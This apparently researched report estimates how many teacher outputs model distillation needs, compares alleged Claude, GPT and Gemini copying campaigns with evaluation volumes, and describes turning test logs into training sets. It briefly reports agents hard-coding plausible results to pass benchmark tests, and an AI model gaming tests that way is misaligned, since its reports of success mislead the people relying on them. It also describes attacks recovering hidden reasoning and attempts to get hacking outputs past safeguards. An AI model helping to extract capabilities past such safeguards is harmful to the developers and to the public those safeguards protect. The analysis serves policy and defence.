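| OpenThoughts3 | 100,000 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 62.8 | 33.7 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 91.2 | 46.9 | 59.1 | 33.5 |
| NaturalThoughts | 10,000 | 79.0 | 41.8 | 59.7 | 31.2 |
| NaturalThoughts | 100,000 | 80.8 | 42.6 | 62.7 | 32.8 |
| NaturalThoughts | 500,000 | 83.1 | 48.6 | 62.3 | 35.2 |

With OpenThoughts3, the first 10,000 examples produced 63% of the total gain on MATH500 but only 5% of the gain on GPQA-Diamond. The MATH500 score seems to flatten after that, partly because it is nearing 100%. Progress was steadier when measured by errors. Increasing the number of examples from 10,000 to 100,000 removed 29% of the student's remaining errors, and increasing it to 1.2 million removed another 26%.

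The subject of the questions mattered as much as their number. On MATH500, 10,000 OpenThoughts3 examples did as well as 500,000 from NaturalThoughts, whose questions mostly don't resemble contest mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, 10,000 NaturalThoughts examples did as well as 100,000 from OpenThoughts3. Different teachers may explain part of these differences, since NaturalThoughts used R1 and OpenThoughts3 used Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

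More examples can also make a student worse. The MMLU-Pro score fell by 3.7 points when the number of OpenThoughts3 examples rose from 100,000 to 1.2 million. The test has 12,032 questions, so the drop is about six standard errors and can't be sampling noise. The student may have lost some breadth by training so heavily on three subjects. Li and colleagues also cut off answers at 16,384 tokens, which may have lowered the score if the student had learned to reason at great length.

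Different test conditions could also explain why two papers disagree about how good these students are. Guha and colleagues report that their best student scored 53.7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 33.2% for DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Li and colleagues list 49.1% for the DeepSeek student and measured 46.9% for the student trained on all 1.2 million examples, which would put it slightly behind DeepSeek's. Both papers show students improving with more examples, but Guha and colleagues' claim to have beaten DeepSeek's student on this test is doubtful.

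### What the extra examples buy

For a strong student, extra examples help mainly with harder problems. Cetin and colleagues list scores for a 32-billion-weight Qwen model after training on 1,000 and on 17,000 traces prepared by Bespoke Labs. With the larger set, its MATH500 score rose only from 92.6% to 93.0%, while its AIME 2024 score rose from 46.7% to 63.3%. The AIME gain is five more problems out of 30, which could be luck, but it fits the results with larger sets. On HMMT, a contest for strong school mathematicians, the OpenThoughts student went from 2.0% to 42.7% after training on 1.2 million examples.

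Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, state that tens of thousands of traces are enough to give a student comparable reasoning ability. With 17,000 examples, the 32-billion-weight student came within 17 points of R1 on AIME 2024, but the corresponding 7-billion-weight student scored only 20.0%, about 60 points behind.

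A student with weaker pretraining can make up some of the difference with more examples. The Qwen student reached 83.2% on MATH500 with 10,000 OpenThoughts3 examples. The 8-billion-weight Llama, which had weaker preparation in mathematics and started 20 points lower, needed 100,000 examples to reach 82.2%.

Small models can gain less from distillation. Luo and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights on 30,000 of R1's mathematics solutions, and its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 10.4% to 11.4%. A Llama model with 3 billion weights gained almost eight percentage points from the same solutions.

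Larger sets seem to add breadth only when their questions are broad. NaturalThoughts kept improving the Qwen student's score on SuperGPQA up to 500,000 examples, while OpenThoughts3 stopped helping after 100,000. On MMLU-Pro, the gains from both sets levelled off. None of the Qwen results in the table exceeds 63%, but a 70-billion-weight Llama scored 78.0% after training on just 1,000 NaturalThoughts examples. No number of examples in these experiments gave a 7-billion-weight student the knowledge that a model ten times its size already had. With 1.2 million examples, the OpenThoughts student's score on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam fell from 12.7% to 10.2%.

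The size and pretraining of the student may therefore matter more in copying a leading model than another few hundred thousand outputs. Li and colleagues trained the 70-billion-weight Llama on 100,000 random NaturalThoughts examples. It beat DeepSeek's own student of the same size, trained on eight times as many examples, by 2.4 points on GPQA-Diamond and 1.2 on SuperGPQA. DeepSeek's student was six points ahead on MATH500, probably because more of its examples were mathematics problems.

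### From examples to tokens

An example can be a few hundred tokens or many thousands. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) published trace lengths for twelve datasets and two teachers, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They gave both teachers about 311,000 questions, mostly in medicine and mathematics, and kept about 283,000 correct answers from each. The table shows six of the datasets.

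| Dataset | Kind of question | Correct traces from Qwen | Mean tokens, Qwen | Mean tokens, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | Simple arithmetic | 416 | 604 | 316 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 7,186 | 1,689 | 633 |
| MedMCQA | Medical entrance exams | 167,277 | 2,015 | 1,072 |
| AQUA-RAT | Algebra word problems | 87,441 | 3,427 | 1,166 |
| MedQA | Medical licensing exams | 9,778 | 3,490 | 1,304 |
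| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 135 | 6,923 | 4,191 |

Multiplying the number of traces by their mean length for all twelve datasets gives about 700 million output tokens for Qwen and 310 million for gpt-oss, or about 2,500 and 1,100 tokens per trace. We can estimate the size of other training sets from these averages and the 6,900 tokens that Qwen used for a hard science question.

| Examples in the set | At 1,100 tokens each | At 2,500 tokens each | At 6,900 tokens each |
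|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 19 million | 43 million | 117 million |
| 114,000 | 125 million | 285 million | 787 million |
| 800,000 | 880 million | 2.0 billion | 5.5 billion |
| 1.2 million | 1.3 billion | 3.0 billion | 8.3 billion |

OpenThoughts3 probably belongs towards the right of the table, because its team found that choosing questions with long responses improved the results. DeepSeek's set is harder to place. Its reasoning examples may have been long, but a quarter of the set covered other tasks, which usually have shorter answers.

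Token counts are no better than example counts as a measure of how much a student learns. Griot and colleagues trained four students on each teacher's traces, three of them with two training methods. In six of the seven comparisons, the student trained on gpt-oss's shorter traces scored higher, and in the seventh the two tied. The Llama with 8 billion weights, for example, reached 75.4% overall with 298 million tokens from gpt-oss and 71.5% with 589 million from Qwen. One likely reason is that students copy the length of their teacher's reasoning. The tests cut off answers at 8,192 tokens, and the students trained on Qwen's traces usually hit that limit more often.

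Shortening one teacher's traces reduced accuracy. Griot and colleagues had other models rewrite Qwen's traces, which cut the training set for a 9-billion-weight student from 635 million tokens to 102 million or 74 million. The student's overall score fell from 86.6% to 83.4% or 81.7%. A copier who stored only the shorter versions would keep most of the benefit. The final answers alone came to 24 million tokens, and the student's best score when trained on them was 78.1%. All the sets contain the same number of examples.

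### Outputs collected and discarded

As with s1, a finished dataset can contain fewer outputs than the researchers collected to build it. When the teacher got a question wrong, Griot and colleagues asked it again, up to a fixed number of times. If they allowed three retries, the roughly 28,000 questions that Qwen never solved would alone have added about 83,000 requests.

It isn't clear that this filtering is worthwhile. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of checking and filtering answers, and none improved the student significantly. Luo and colleagues had three solutions for each question. A student trained on one picked at random averaged 51.8% on the mathematics tests, while two methods of selecting solutions from the same pool gave 50.6% and 50.7%. An evaluator's grades may therefore add less value to its archive than one would expect, at least for short reasoning problems. Correct answers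 might matter more for long agentic transcripts, where a failed attempt can include hours of unproductive steps.

Extra answers to a question are more useful if the copier keeps them as training examples. Guha and colleagues found that they could enlarge a training set at least 16-fold by collecting several answers to each question, and that this improved the student a lot. At 16 answers per question, 1.2 million examples require only 75,000 different questions.

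Finding a good recipe can take more outputs than the final set contains. Guha and colleagues compared 62 sources of questions (27 for code, 21 for mathematics and 14 for science) by collecting 31,600 answers from R1 for each source and training a student on them. This first stage alone took nearly two million answers. With the same teacher and number of examples, the student trained on the best mathematics source averaged 58.8% on the mathematics tests, while one trained on a source near the bottom of the ranking averaged 38.6%. The team published its recipe, so anyone copying a model later can skip most of this search.

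Choosing harder questions can reduce the number of examples needed. Li and colleagues selected 100,000 questions on which R1 and an ordinary Llama model gave different answers, a sign that the questions were hard. Their 8-billion-weight student scored 45.2% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 42.5% for 100,000 random examples and 48.3% for 500,000. Selecting questions this way therefore gave almost half the improvement that came from using five times as many random examples. With 500,000 examples, though, this method did worse than random selection.

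### The best teacher may not be the strongest model

QwQ-32B scores lower than R1 on the tests that Guha and colleagues used, but its students did better than R1's, so the team used it as the teacher for their final set. Cetin and colleagues trained a model with only 7 billion weights specifically to teach. They gave it each question with the correct solution and asked it to write an explanation connecting the two. During training, the teacher earned a higher reward when its explanation raised the probability that a student model assigned to the correct solution, and when the student also assigned a high probability to each step of the explanation without access to the solution.

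Students trained on the small teacher's explanations did better than those trained on the Bespoke Labs traces, which came from R1, a model nearly a hundred times the teacher's size. This was true for students with 7 and 32 billion weights, for sets of 1,000 and 17,000 examples, and on all three tests. Many of the 12 differences could individually be due to luck, but luck is unlikely to explain why all of them favored the small teacher. The method needs questions that already have solutions. It also wasn't fully independent of larger models, because Cetin and colleagues first briefly trained the small teacher on an open set of reasoning data.

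A student can also lose abilities if its teacher's traces suit it badly. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on R1's raw mathematics solutions, its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 87% to 67%. They then trained another model to rewrite the 8,819 solutions that contained abandoned approaches, and left the other 21,000 or so unchanged. With the same number of examples and no new outputs from R1, the student scored 88% on ARC-Challenge and gained 2.4 points in mathematics. Raw traces did much less damage to the two Llama students.

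A developer can therefore train its own specialised teacher for mathematics instead of copying a leading closed model. It has more reason to collect a closed model's outputs in fields where open models are clearly weaker, and American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing so on a large scale.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Shrestha and colleagues improved their puzzle-trained student without more teacher outputs by using reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct answers. The method also works on a larger scale. Guha and colleagues include two models that other developers built from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with reinforcement learning. For one of them, AceReason, training on 57,000 problems raised the average score over 12 tests from 42.9% to 52.9%, or by about nine points if we use the higher GPQA-Diamond score for the starting model. If we measured the effect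 of distillation by testing only the finished model, we would overstate it, because the last gains came from reinforcement learning.

With a strong enough starting model, reinforcement learning can replace most of the teacher's examples. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, without any reasoning examples, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero generated all of the roughly 5.3 million outputs used in training, 512 for each of 10,400 steps. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand examples of clearer reasoning, then used reinforcement learning again.

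A developer with a comparable starting model could take those first few thousand examples from a rival's model and produce the millions that follow on its own computers. Limiting requests so that no one could collect 800,000 outputs would do little to stop this. The developer would still need a lot of computing power and many problems with checkable answers, which are easier to find in mathematics and programming than in most other fields.

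## Reported campaigns to copy Claude, GPT and Gemini

A few thousand examples may be enough to begin training a strong student model, but American companies say their Chinese rivals have taken millions of outputs. The accusations go back to January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1. Sherry reports in *OpenAI Seems Concerned That DeepSeek Copied Its Work* that OpenAI said then that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs but declined to give details. Counts of requests followed about a year later.

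### The volumes alleged

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of sending its Claude models more than 16 million requests (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). The same month, Google reported a single campaign of over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. By April the White House had taken up the issue. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes a government memorandum that described the campaigns as deliberate and industrial in scale.

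Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, as Uren (2026) noted in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave counts for Alibaba and four other companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI released their advisory the same month. OpenAI also issued a statement that month about a two-day burst of requests in July, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes the statement.

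| Published | Accuser | Accused | Period | Volume | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 requests | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Moonshot | Not stated | Over 3.4 million requests | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million requests | Agentic coding, tool use |
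| February 2026 | Google | Not stated | Not stated | Over 100,000 requests | Not stated |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million requests | Reasoning, agentic tasks, software engineering |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million requests | Reasoning |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million requests | Reasoning |
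| September 2026 | Anthropic | Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million requests | Reasoning, hacking |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 requests | Coding, conversation |
| September 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI | Six companies | Since late 2024 | Billions of tokens in millions of requests | Reasoning, coding, agentic functions, writing |
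| September 2026 | OpenAI | People linked to Moonshot, perhaps others | 24 and 25 July 2026 | 16,000 requests | Hidden reasoning |

Anthropic's five September counts add up to about 190 million requests, nearly 12 times its February total. The totals aren't strictly comparable, because the February post omits how long each campaign lasted and Anthropic may have become better at spotting them. The September counts come with dates, so daily averages can be calculated. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million requests a day over three months, with a peak of nearly three million. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 a day over two weeks, more than five times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

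The advisory is much vaguer. It reports billions of tokens in millions of requests, which could mean a few hundred tokens per request or many thousands. "Millions" is also an odd description of the total, because the advisory covers more teacher models and a longer period than Anthropic's September report, so it should include most of Anthropic's 190 million.

MiniMax, at least, seems to have wanted to copy the newest model. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

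### What the request counts include

None of these numbers is the size of a training set. In agentic coding, a request is usually one step of an attempt. At 50 requests per attempt, as in the earlier software repair example, MiniMax's 13 million requests would amount to about 260,000 attempts.

Some of the requests also had other purposes. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers its replies. Moonshot kept at least some of the replies for training, but Anthropic doesn't say what share. Most of the requests from Z.ai, which Anthropic calls Zhipu, were for cleaning up outputs it had already collected. A developer that collects a trace with one request and cleans it up with three more has made four requests for one training example.

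The 16,000 requests OpenAI reported were attempts to obtain hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware notes that they were "not necessarily successful" and that OpenAI gave no success rate. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that in later internal tests, automated attacks recovered hidden reasoning 54% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2% of the time from its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. 16,000 requests would yield about 8,600 traces at the first rate and 32 at the second. These figures are not estimates for the July campaign, which involved other attackers and perhaps other models.

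The two busy days were only part of that campaign. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users, compared with the just over 4,000 who sent the 16,000 requests.

Other counts are probably too low, partly because companies can't count campaigns they don't notice. The totals also leave out outputs that a developer gets by buying records of other people's conversations with a model. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained on some of these records. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes the trade in such records as especially hard to stop, because the people who had the conversations were legitimate users.

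### Evidence for the accusations

In its February post, Anthropic says it identified the three companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and other technical traces. It linked DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and found that metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's public product plans. This evidence is plausible, but the post only summarises it, so outsiders can't check it.

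OpenAI's case is weaker. It attributes a core part of the July activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, but says it is unclear whether all the operators worked for one actor. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls the activity "consistent with" unauthorised distillation, which claims less than saying that Moonshot trained a model on the results.

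Anthropic and OpenAI also have something to gain from the accusations, because they compete with the companies they name. In its February post, Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China. It contends that much of Chinese progress comes from American models and is wrongly taken as proof that the limits have failed. This argument holds only if distillation contributed a lot, so Anthropic has a reason to emphasise large volumes.

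Several companies accuse the same rivals, which lends the accusations some support. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, treats a memo about DeepSeek that OpenAI sent to Congress as corroboration of Anthropic's account. However, Anthropic shares technical indicators with other American developers and says that some of them helped it identify the culprits, so two companies could make the same mistake by relying on the same indicators.

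Beijing rejects the accusations. According to Tom's Hardware, it has promised countermeasures if Washington uses the accusations as a pretext to contain Chinese AI. In July, Moonshot denied that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said at the time that it was "too early" to judge whether Moonshot had copied his company's models. Moonshot's denial could be true even if it used Claude's or GPT's outputs for one part of the training.

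The American advisory gets dates wrong in its section on DeepSeek, although it should be the strongest evidence because the agencies can draw on intelligence that the companies lack. It lists 12 models whose outputs DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the advisory dates R1's release to early 2025, and V3 came out before R1. At least eight of the 12 models had not been released by then, including Claude 3.7 (released in February 2025), Grok 4 and GPT-5. Another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in late September 2025, well after the period the advisory gives.

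DeepSeek released updated versions of both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those. That would explain why most of the later teachers are on the list, but the stated period would still be wrong. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also on the list and were available before R1, so the error doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it makes the advisory poor evidence about which outputs went into the original R1.

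The advisory's claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 raises a similar problem. Anthropic published Fable 5's safety report in June 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, which would leave only the last few weeks of training to use the data. Anthropic's September report mentions only one copying case involving Fable or the more restricted Mythos models, an attempt on Fable by Z.ai. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though the agencies may know of something that Anthropic did not publish.

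### How much the students gained

Even if every count is right, the counts measure how much the companies collected, not how much they needed. The NSA, CISA and FBI infer need from volume when they take the scale of the campaigns as a sign that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese AI development. A company with cheap access to a strong model might collect far more than it can use, because it doesn't know in advance which outputs will help. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict AI models.

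Answering that would require training two copies of the same starting model, one on the closed model's outputs and the other on the best available substitute, since the experiments with R1 and QwQ-32B showed that open models can be good teachers. Only the accused companies have the starting models, the collected outputs and the rest of the training data, and no outside party has published such a comparison. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 measure finished models, so they cannot separate the effect of distillation from everything else their developers did.

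MiniMax's campaign came closest to being one an outsider could follow, because Anthropic detected it before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic says this gave it an unprecedented view of the process, from collecting data to launching the model, but its post doesn't estimate how much the model improved.

Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work with "fewer exchanges than those harvested" in the campaigns. This agrees with the published experiments, but it is a very loose upper bound because the campaigns in the September report ranged from just over 400,000 requests to over 151 million. The report gives neither the number of outputs Anthropic used nor the size of the student.

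DeepSeek has put V3's training cost at about $5.6 million, which the advisory calls misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. Buying the outputs would have added little to that figure. At Anthropic's price of $25 per million output tokens for Opus 5, ten billion tokens cost $250,000, less than 5% of DeepSeek's total. The omission is serious only if DeepSeek would have had to spend far more to produce equally useful data without the teacher model, which again depends on how much the outputs helped.

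Anthropic says Z.ai ran a campaign to copy hacking skill shortly before it released GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 was already unusually strong at hacking for its overall score, so this campaign probably didn't cause that strength. An earlier one might have, since the advisory says Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude by mid-2026.

### OpenAI's test of hacking skill

OpenAI has run the kind of controlled comparison that is missing for the Chinese models, though on a narrower question. In the study, which it described in November 2026, every training run started from the same pretrained student. OpenAI trained two versions of this student on a teacher model's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. The baseline version's training data contained what a user normally sees, which is the final responses, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's interactions with tools.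 The other version's data included the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

OpenAI then tested both students on cybersecurity benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually did better, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). After OpenAI trained both students further with reinforcement learning, the student with the exact traces did better only when it could use the largest amount of computation tested, and the baseline student did better when less was available.

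Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the same result more favourably, saying the advantage "persisted at higher inference budgets". An inference budget is the computation a model may use while working on a task. The split may have arisen because the student with the exact traces learned to reason at greater length, which helps only if it has enough budget to finish. The students that Griot and colleagues trained on longer traces had a similar problem when the tests cut off their answers.

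OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces can limit how much hacking skill a copier obtains. The first result supports this, but the second makes the protection look weaker. The baseline student was trained without raw traces, yet after reinforcement learning it was the better of the two at hacking at all but the largest budget. But the largest budget may matter most to a government, because AISI found that hacking performance keeps improving as models get more tokens.

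Neither press account gives the number of training examples, the students' scores or the size of the gaps, so an evaluator can't work out from them how many transcripts would be too many. The study also compares two distilled students with each other, so the published result concerns the extra value of the traces. The baseline student's improvement over its own starting point would matter more here, because that student was trained on the kind of material an evaluator with ordinary black-box access would have.

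The choice of tasks may be the most important part of the set-up. OpenAI trained the students on programming and defensive work, then measured skills an attacker could also use. Anthropic similarly reports from its own research that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or hacking work even though the collected outputs contained little about either. If both are right, a foreign evaluator that runs only harmless coding tests could still collect outputs from which a model could learn some hacking.

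Outputs on hacking itself would presumably teach more, but copiers have had trouble getting them. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to collect them from Fable but gave up because the safeguards made its efforts less effective. Z.ai then turned to models whose safeguards it considered weaker. Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot use. AISI and CAISI have tested models in this class, and CAISI turned off the system-level safeguards for its tests. Their archives are tiny compared with 151 million requests, but they contain successful network attacks of a kind that no copying campaign has obtained, according to Anthropic.

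### Claude as a grader

DeepSeek's 150,000 requests were the fewest of any campaign in Anthropic's February post, but some may have been more useful for training than their length suggests. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model for reinforcement learning by having it grade answers against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain.

A student that learns from a grader doesn't copy the teacher's text. It writes its own and finds out how good it was. Suppose it writes *k* answers to the same question and the grader gives them scores *r*₁ to *r*ₖ. In the method DeepSeek used to train R1, each answer then gets an advantage of

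$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where *r̄* is the average score for that question and *s* is the standard deviation of the scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four answers score 2, 5, 5 and 8, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The student moves towards the last answer and away from the first, and the two average ones have little effect.

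The grader's output can be a single number. If Claude had returned five tokens for each of 150,000 answers, it would have produced 750,000 output tokens, fewer than the 4.7 million in the s1 training set. If it had explained each score in 300 tokens, it would have produced 45 million. In both cases, most of the training text would come from the student's own answers, which could be thousands of tokens long. A limit on output tokens would therefore do little to stop this kind of distillation, although a limit on requests might.

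In a reinforcement learning run as long as R1-Zero's, 150,000 grades would cover only about 3% of the outputs. A developer could train its own grading model on Claude's scores and use it to grade the rest. Anthropic doesn't say how many of DeepSeek's requests were for grading, or whether DeepSeek trained and used a grading model this way.

Z.ai and Xiaomi also used Claude to judge answers, according to Anthropic's September report. In Z.ai's hacking campaign, Claude Opus 4.6 mainly graded another American model's solutions. A copier hardly needs Claude to grade mathematics and programming, because a program can check the answers. A strong model's grades are more useful for legal analysis, long reports and other work without a single right answer.

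An ordinary capability evaluation produces few outputs of this kind, because the model under test solves the tasks and someone else grades the answers. But evaluators sometimes use a strong closed model to grade the work of other models. An institute that had Claude grade 150,000 answers would hold as many judgments as DeepSeek could have obtained from all the requests in the February count, even if the institute had never tested Claude.

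## Evaluation and distillation volumes side by side

Anthropic attributes more than 151 million requests to Alibaba. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests with a total of 6,252 scored attempts. That is about 24,000 requests for every scored attempt, but one attempt can take many requests. If each attempt took 50, the 151 million requests would equal about three million attempts, less than 500 times the number in the nine tests.

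The table compares the main tests, training sets and copying campaigns in the same four units. R marks published figures, and D marks figures derived from published ones, sometimes using a guess.

| Case | Distinct tasks | Attempts or examples | Requests | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests of one model** | | | | |
| CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 | At least 1,156 (D) | About 2,000 (D) | Up to 132,000 (D) | Under 300 million (D) |
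| Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5 | 5,156 (D) | 6,252 (D) | 82,000 to 590,000 (D) | 128 million (R) |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, average model | About 1,100 (D) | About 2,400 (D) | About 26,000 (D) | About 25 million (D) |
| METR's time horizon suite | 228 (R) | About 1,000 (R) | Unknown | Unknown |
| AISI's hacking tests | 71 (D) | 360 (D) | Unknown | Up to 38 million (D) |
| CAISI's cyber refusal test | 30 (R) | 930 (D) | 930 (D) | 465,000 (D) |
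| **Training sets** | | | | |
| s1, first version | 59,029 (R) | 1,000 kept (R) | 59,029 (R) | 210 million collected (D), 4.7 million kept (R) |
| s1, second version | 1,000 (R) | 1,000 (R) | About 1,000 (D) | Unknown |
| LIMO | 817 (R) | 817 (R) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Qwen3.5 traces, mostly medicine and mathematics | 311,000 (R) | 283,000 kept (R) | Over 311,000 (D) | About 700 million kept (D) |
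| DeepSeek-R1's students | Unknown | 800,000 (R) | Over 800,000 (D) | 0.9 to 5.5 billion (D) |
| OpenThoughts3 | 75,000 (D) | 1.2 million (R) | At least 1.2 million (D) | 1.3 to 8.3 billion (D) |
| **Alleged campaigns** | | | | |
| DeepSeek, February count | Unknown | Unknown | Over 150,000 (R) | Unknown |
| MiniMax | Unknown | About 260,000 (D) | Over 13 million (R) | Unknown |
| Alibaba | Unknown | About 3 million (D) | Over 151 million (R) | Unknown |

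The least certain entries are the requests and output tokens for agentic tests. The CAISI figures assume 2,000-token replies and that every attempt ran to its limit. The leaderboard figures assume 1,000-token replies, and the AISI figure assumes that 2% of all tokens are output. For the Intelligence Index, the lower request count assumes 50 requests per agentic attempt, and the higher one assumes that every attempt ran to its step limit. The attempt counts for the two largest campaigns also assume 50 requests per attempt.

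### How the ranking changes with the unit

The general tests take more attempts than the thousand-example training sets have examples, but far fewer than the large sets have. The Intelligence Index takes about six times as many attempts as s1 had examples, but DeepSeek's student models trained on 128 times as many examples as the index has attempts. AISI's hacking tests take 360 attempts, fewer than even LIMO's training set has examples.

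An evaluator looks much more like a copier when we count requests. Even at 50 requests per agentic attempt, the index takes more requests than the first version of s1, and over half as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Repeating the agentic tasks in two more scaffolds brings their total to about 233,000 requests, well above the DeepSeek figure. A company that watches only request volume could easily mistake this evaluator for a copier.

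The gap between the same two cases also depends on the unit counted. OpenThoughts3 has about 15 times as many distinct tasks as the index and 192 times as many examples, but only 10 to 65 times as many output tokens. The ratio of examples is the largest because the OpenThoughts team collected 16 answers to each question, while most questions in the index are answered once.

### Turning a test log into a training set

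To convert the log of one Intelligence Index run into training data, someone would first keep only one attempt per task, which reduces 6,252 attempts to 5,156.

The second step is to set aside short factual answers. All 3,000 questions in AA-Omniscience are factual, as are 500 of the 1,000 in HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis divides equally between knowledge and reasoning. Removing these 3,500 leaves 1,656 tasks. Keeping the short answers could make the copy worse. When Griot and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on final answers alone, it learned to reply with about two tokens and scored 18% overall, compared with 71.5% after training on Qwen's full traces.

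The third step is to keep only the correct attempts, which the evaluator has already identified. The table shows how many would remain if the model succeeded on 30% or 70% of tasks, and how many would remain under some other selection methods.

| Selection | Before grading | Correct at 30% | Correct at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per task, no short factual answers | 1,656 | 497 | 1,159 |
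| The same, without any exam questions | 1,156 | 347 | 809 |
| No short factual answers, every repeat kept | 2,752 | 826 | 1,926 |
| Agentic tasks only, one attempt each | 1,016 | 305 | 711 |
| The two coding tests only, one attempt each | 198 | 59 | 139 |

Leading models probably fall between the two rates. Opus 5 scored 44 on the index and GPT-6 Astra scored 57, although the index isn't a pure success rate. The higher rate is similar to one from a real dataset. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and web research, reports that 15,748 of 22,309 agent transcripts, or about 71%, passed a verifier.

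Some tests define a correct answer more loosely than others. Terminal-Bench runs a set of automatic checks, and AutomationBench-AA inspects the final state of the simulated office software. For GDP.pdf, a language model checks whether each answer meets every requirement on a list. AA-Briefcase has no single right answer, so someone copying the model would have to choose a cut-off for counting an answer as correct.

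Some attempts that pass are also poor examples. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that had written plausible results directly into their code to pass a benchmark's tests. A student model trained on those transcripts would learn to cheat. Agents that corrected a mistake partway through were 1.5 to 4 times more likely to succeed, so many successful transcripts probably show an error and its correction, which is useful to learn from.

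Discarding repeats may be too cautious, since Guha and colleagues improved a student model by keeping up to 16 answers to the same question. With repeats, the log yields between 826 and 1,926 examples. It also contains a lot of text per example. If agentic attempts produced half of Opus 5's 128 million output tokens, they averaged about 41,000 tokens each, and the 305 to 711 correct ones would contain 13 to 29 million, compared with 4.7 million in the s1 set. However, some of Opus 5's tokens may be reasoning that the evaluator never sees.

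The evaluator's files would also contain grades from other closed models. Artificial Analysis grades AA-Briefcase with panels of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. GDP.pdf has 1,275 grading criteria and five attempts per task, so if its grader scores each criterion separately, it makes 6,375 judgments per model tested, which is more than the number of attempts in the whole index.

### What the remaining examples could teach

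Judging by LIMO and s1, copying a teacher's manner of reasoning takes about 497 to 1,159 examples. This assumes that the evaluator can see the reasoning traces and that the student already knows most of the subject.

The log contains much less material for copying one domain. It has only 59 to 139 correct coding transcripts, or 178 to 416 if the copier keeps repeats. Developers who train agents generally use far more. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes testing recipes for coding and command-line agents, each with 10,000 transcripts from the open model GLM-4.7. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a web research agent trained on 33,000 transcripts, which its developers collected from proprietary models and then filtered.

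At least one developer has attempted distillation with a smaller set. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) describes a research agent with 27 billion weights whose developers collected 15,792 transcripts but trained on only 2,397. Those transcripts contain about 291 million tokens, of which only 6.2 million, or 2%, were outputs that the student learned to reproduce, and the rest were context. Developers chose these sizes, so a smaller set might also have worked.

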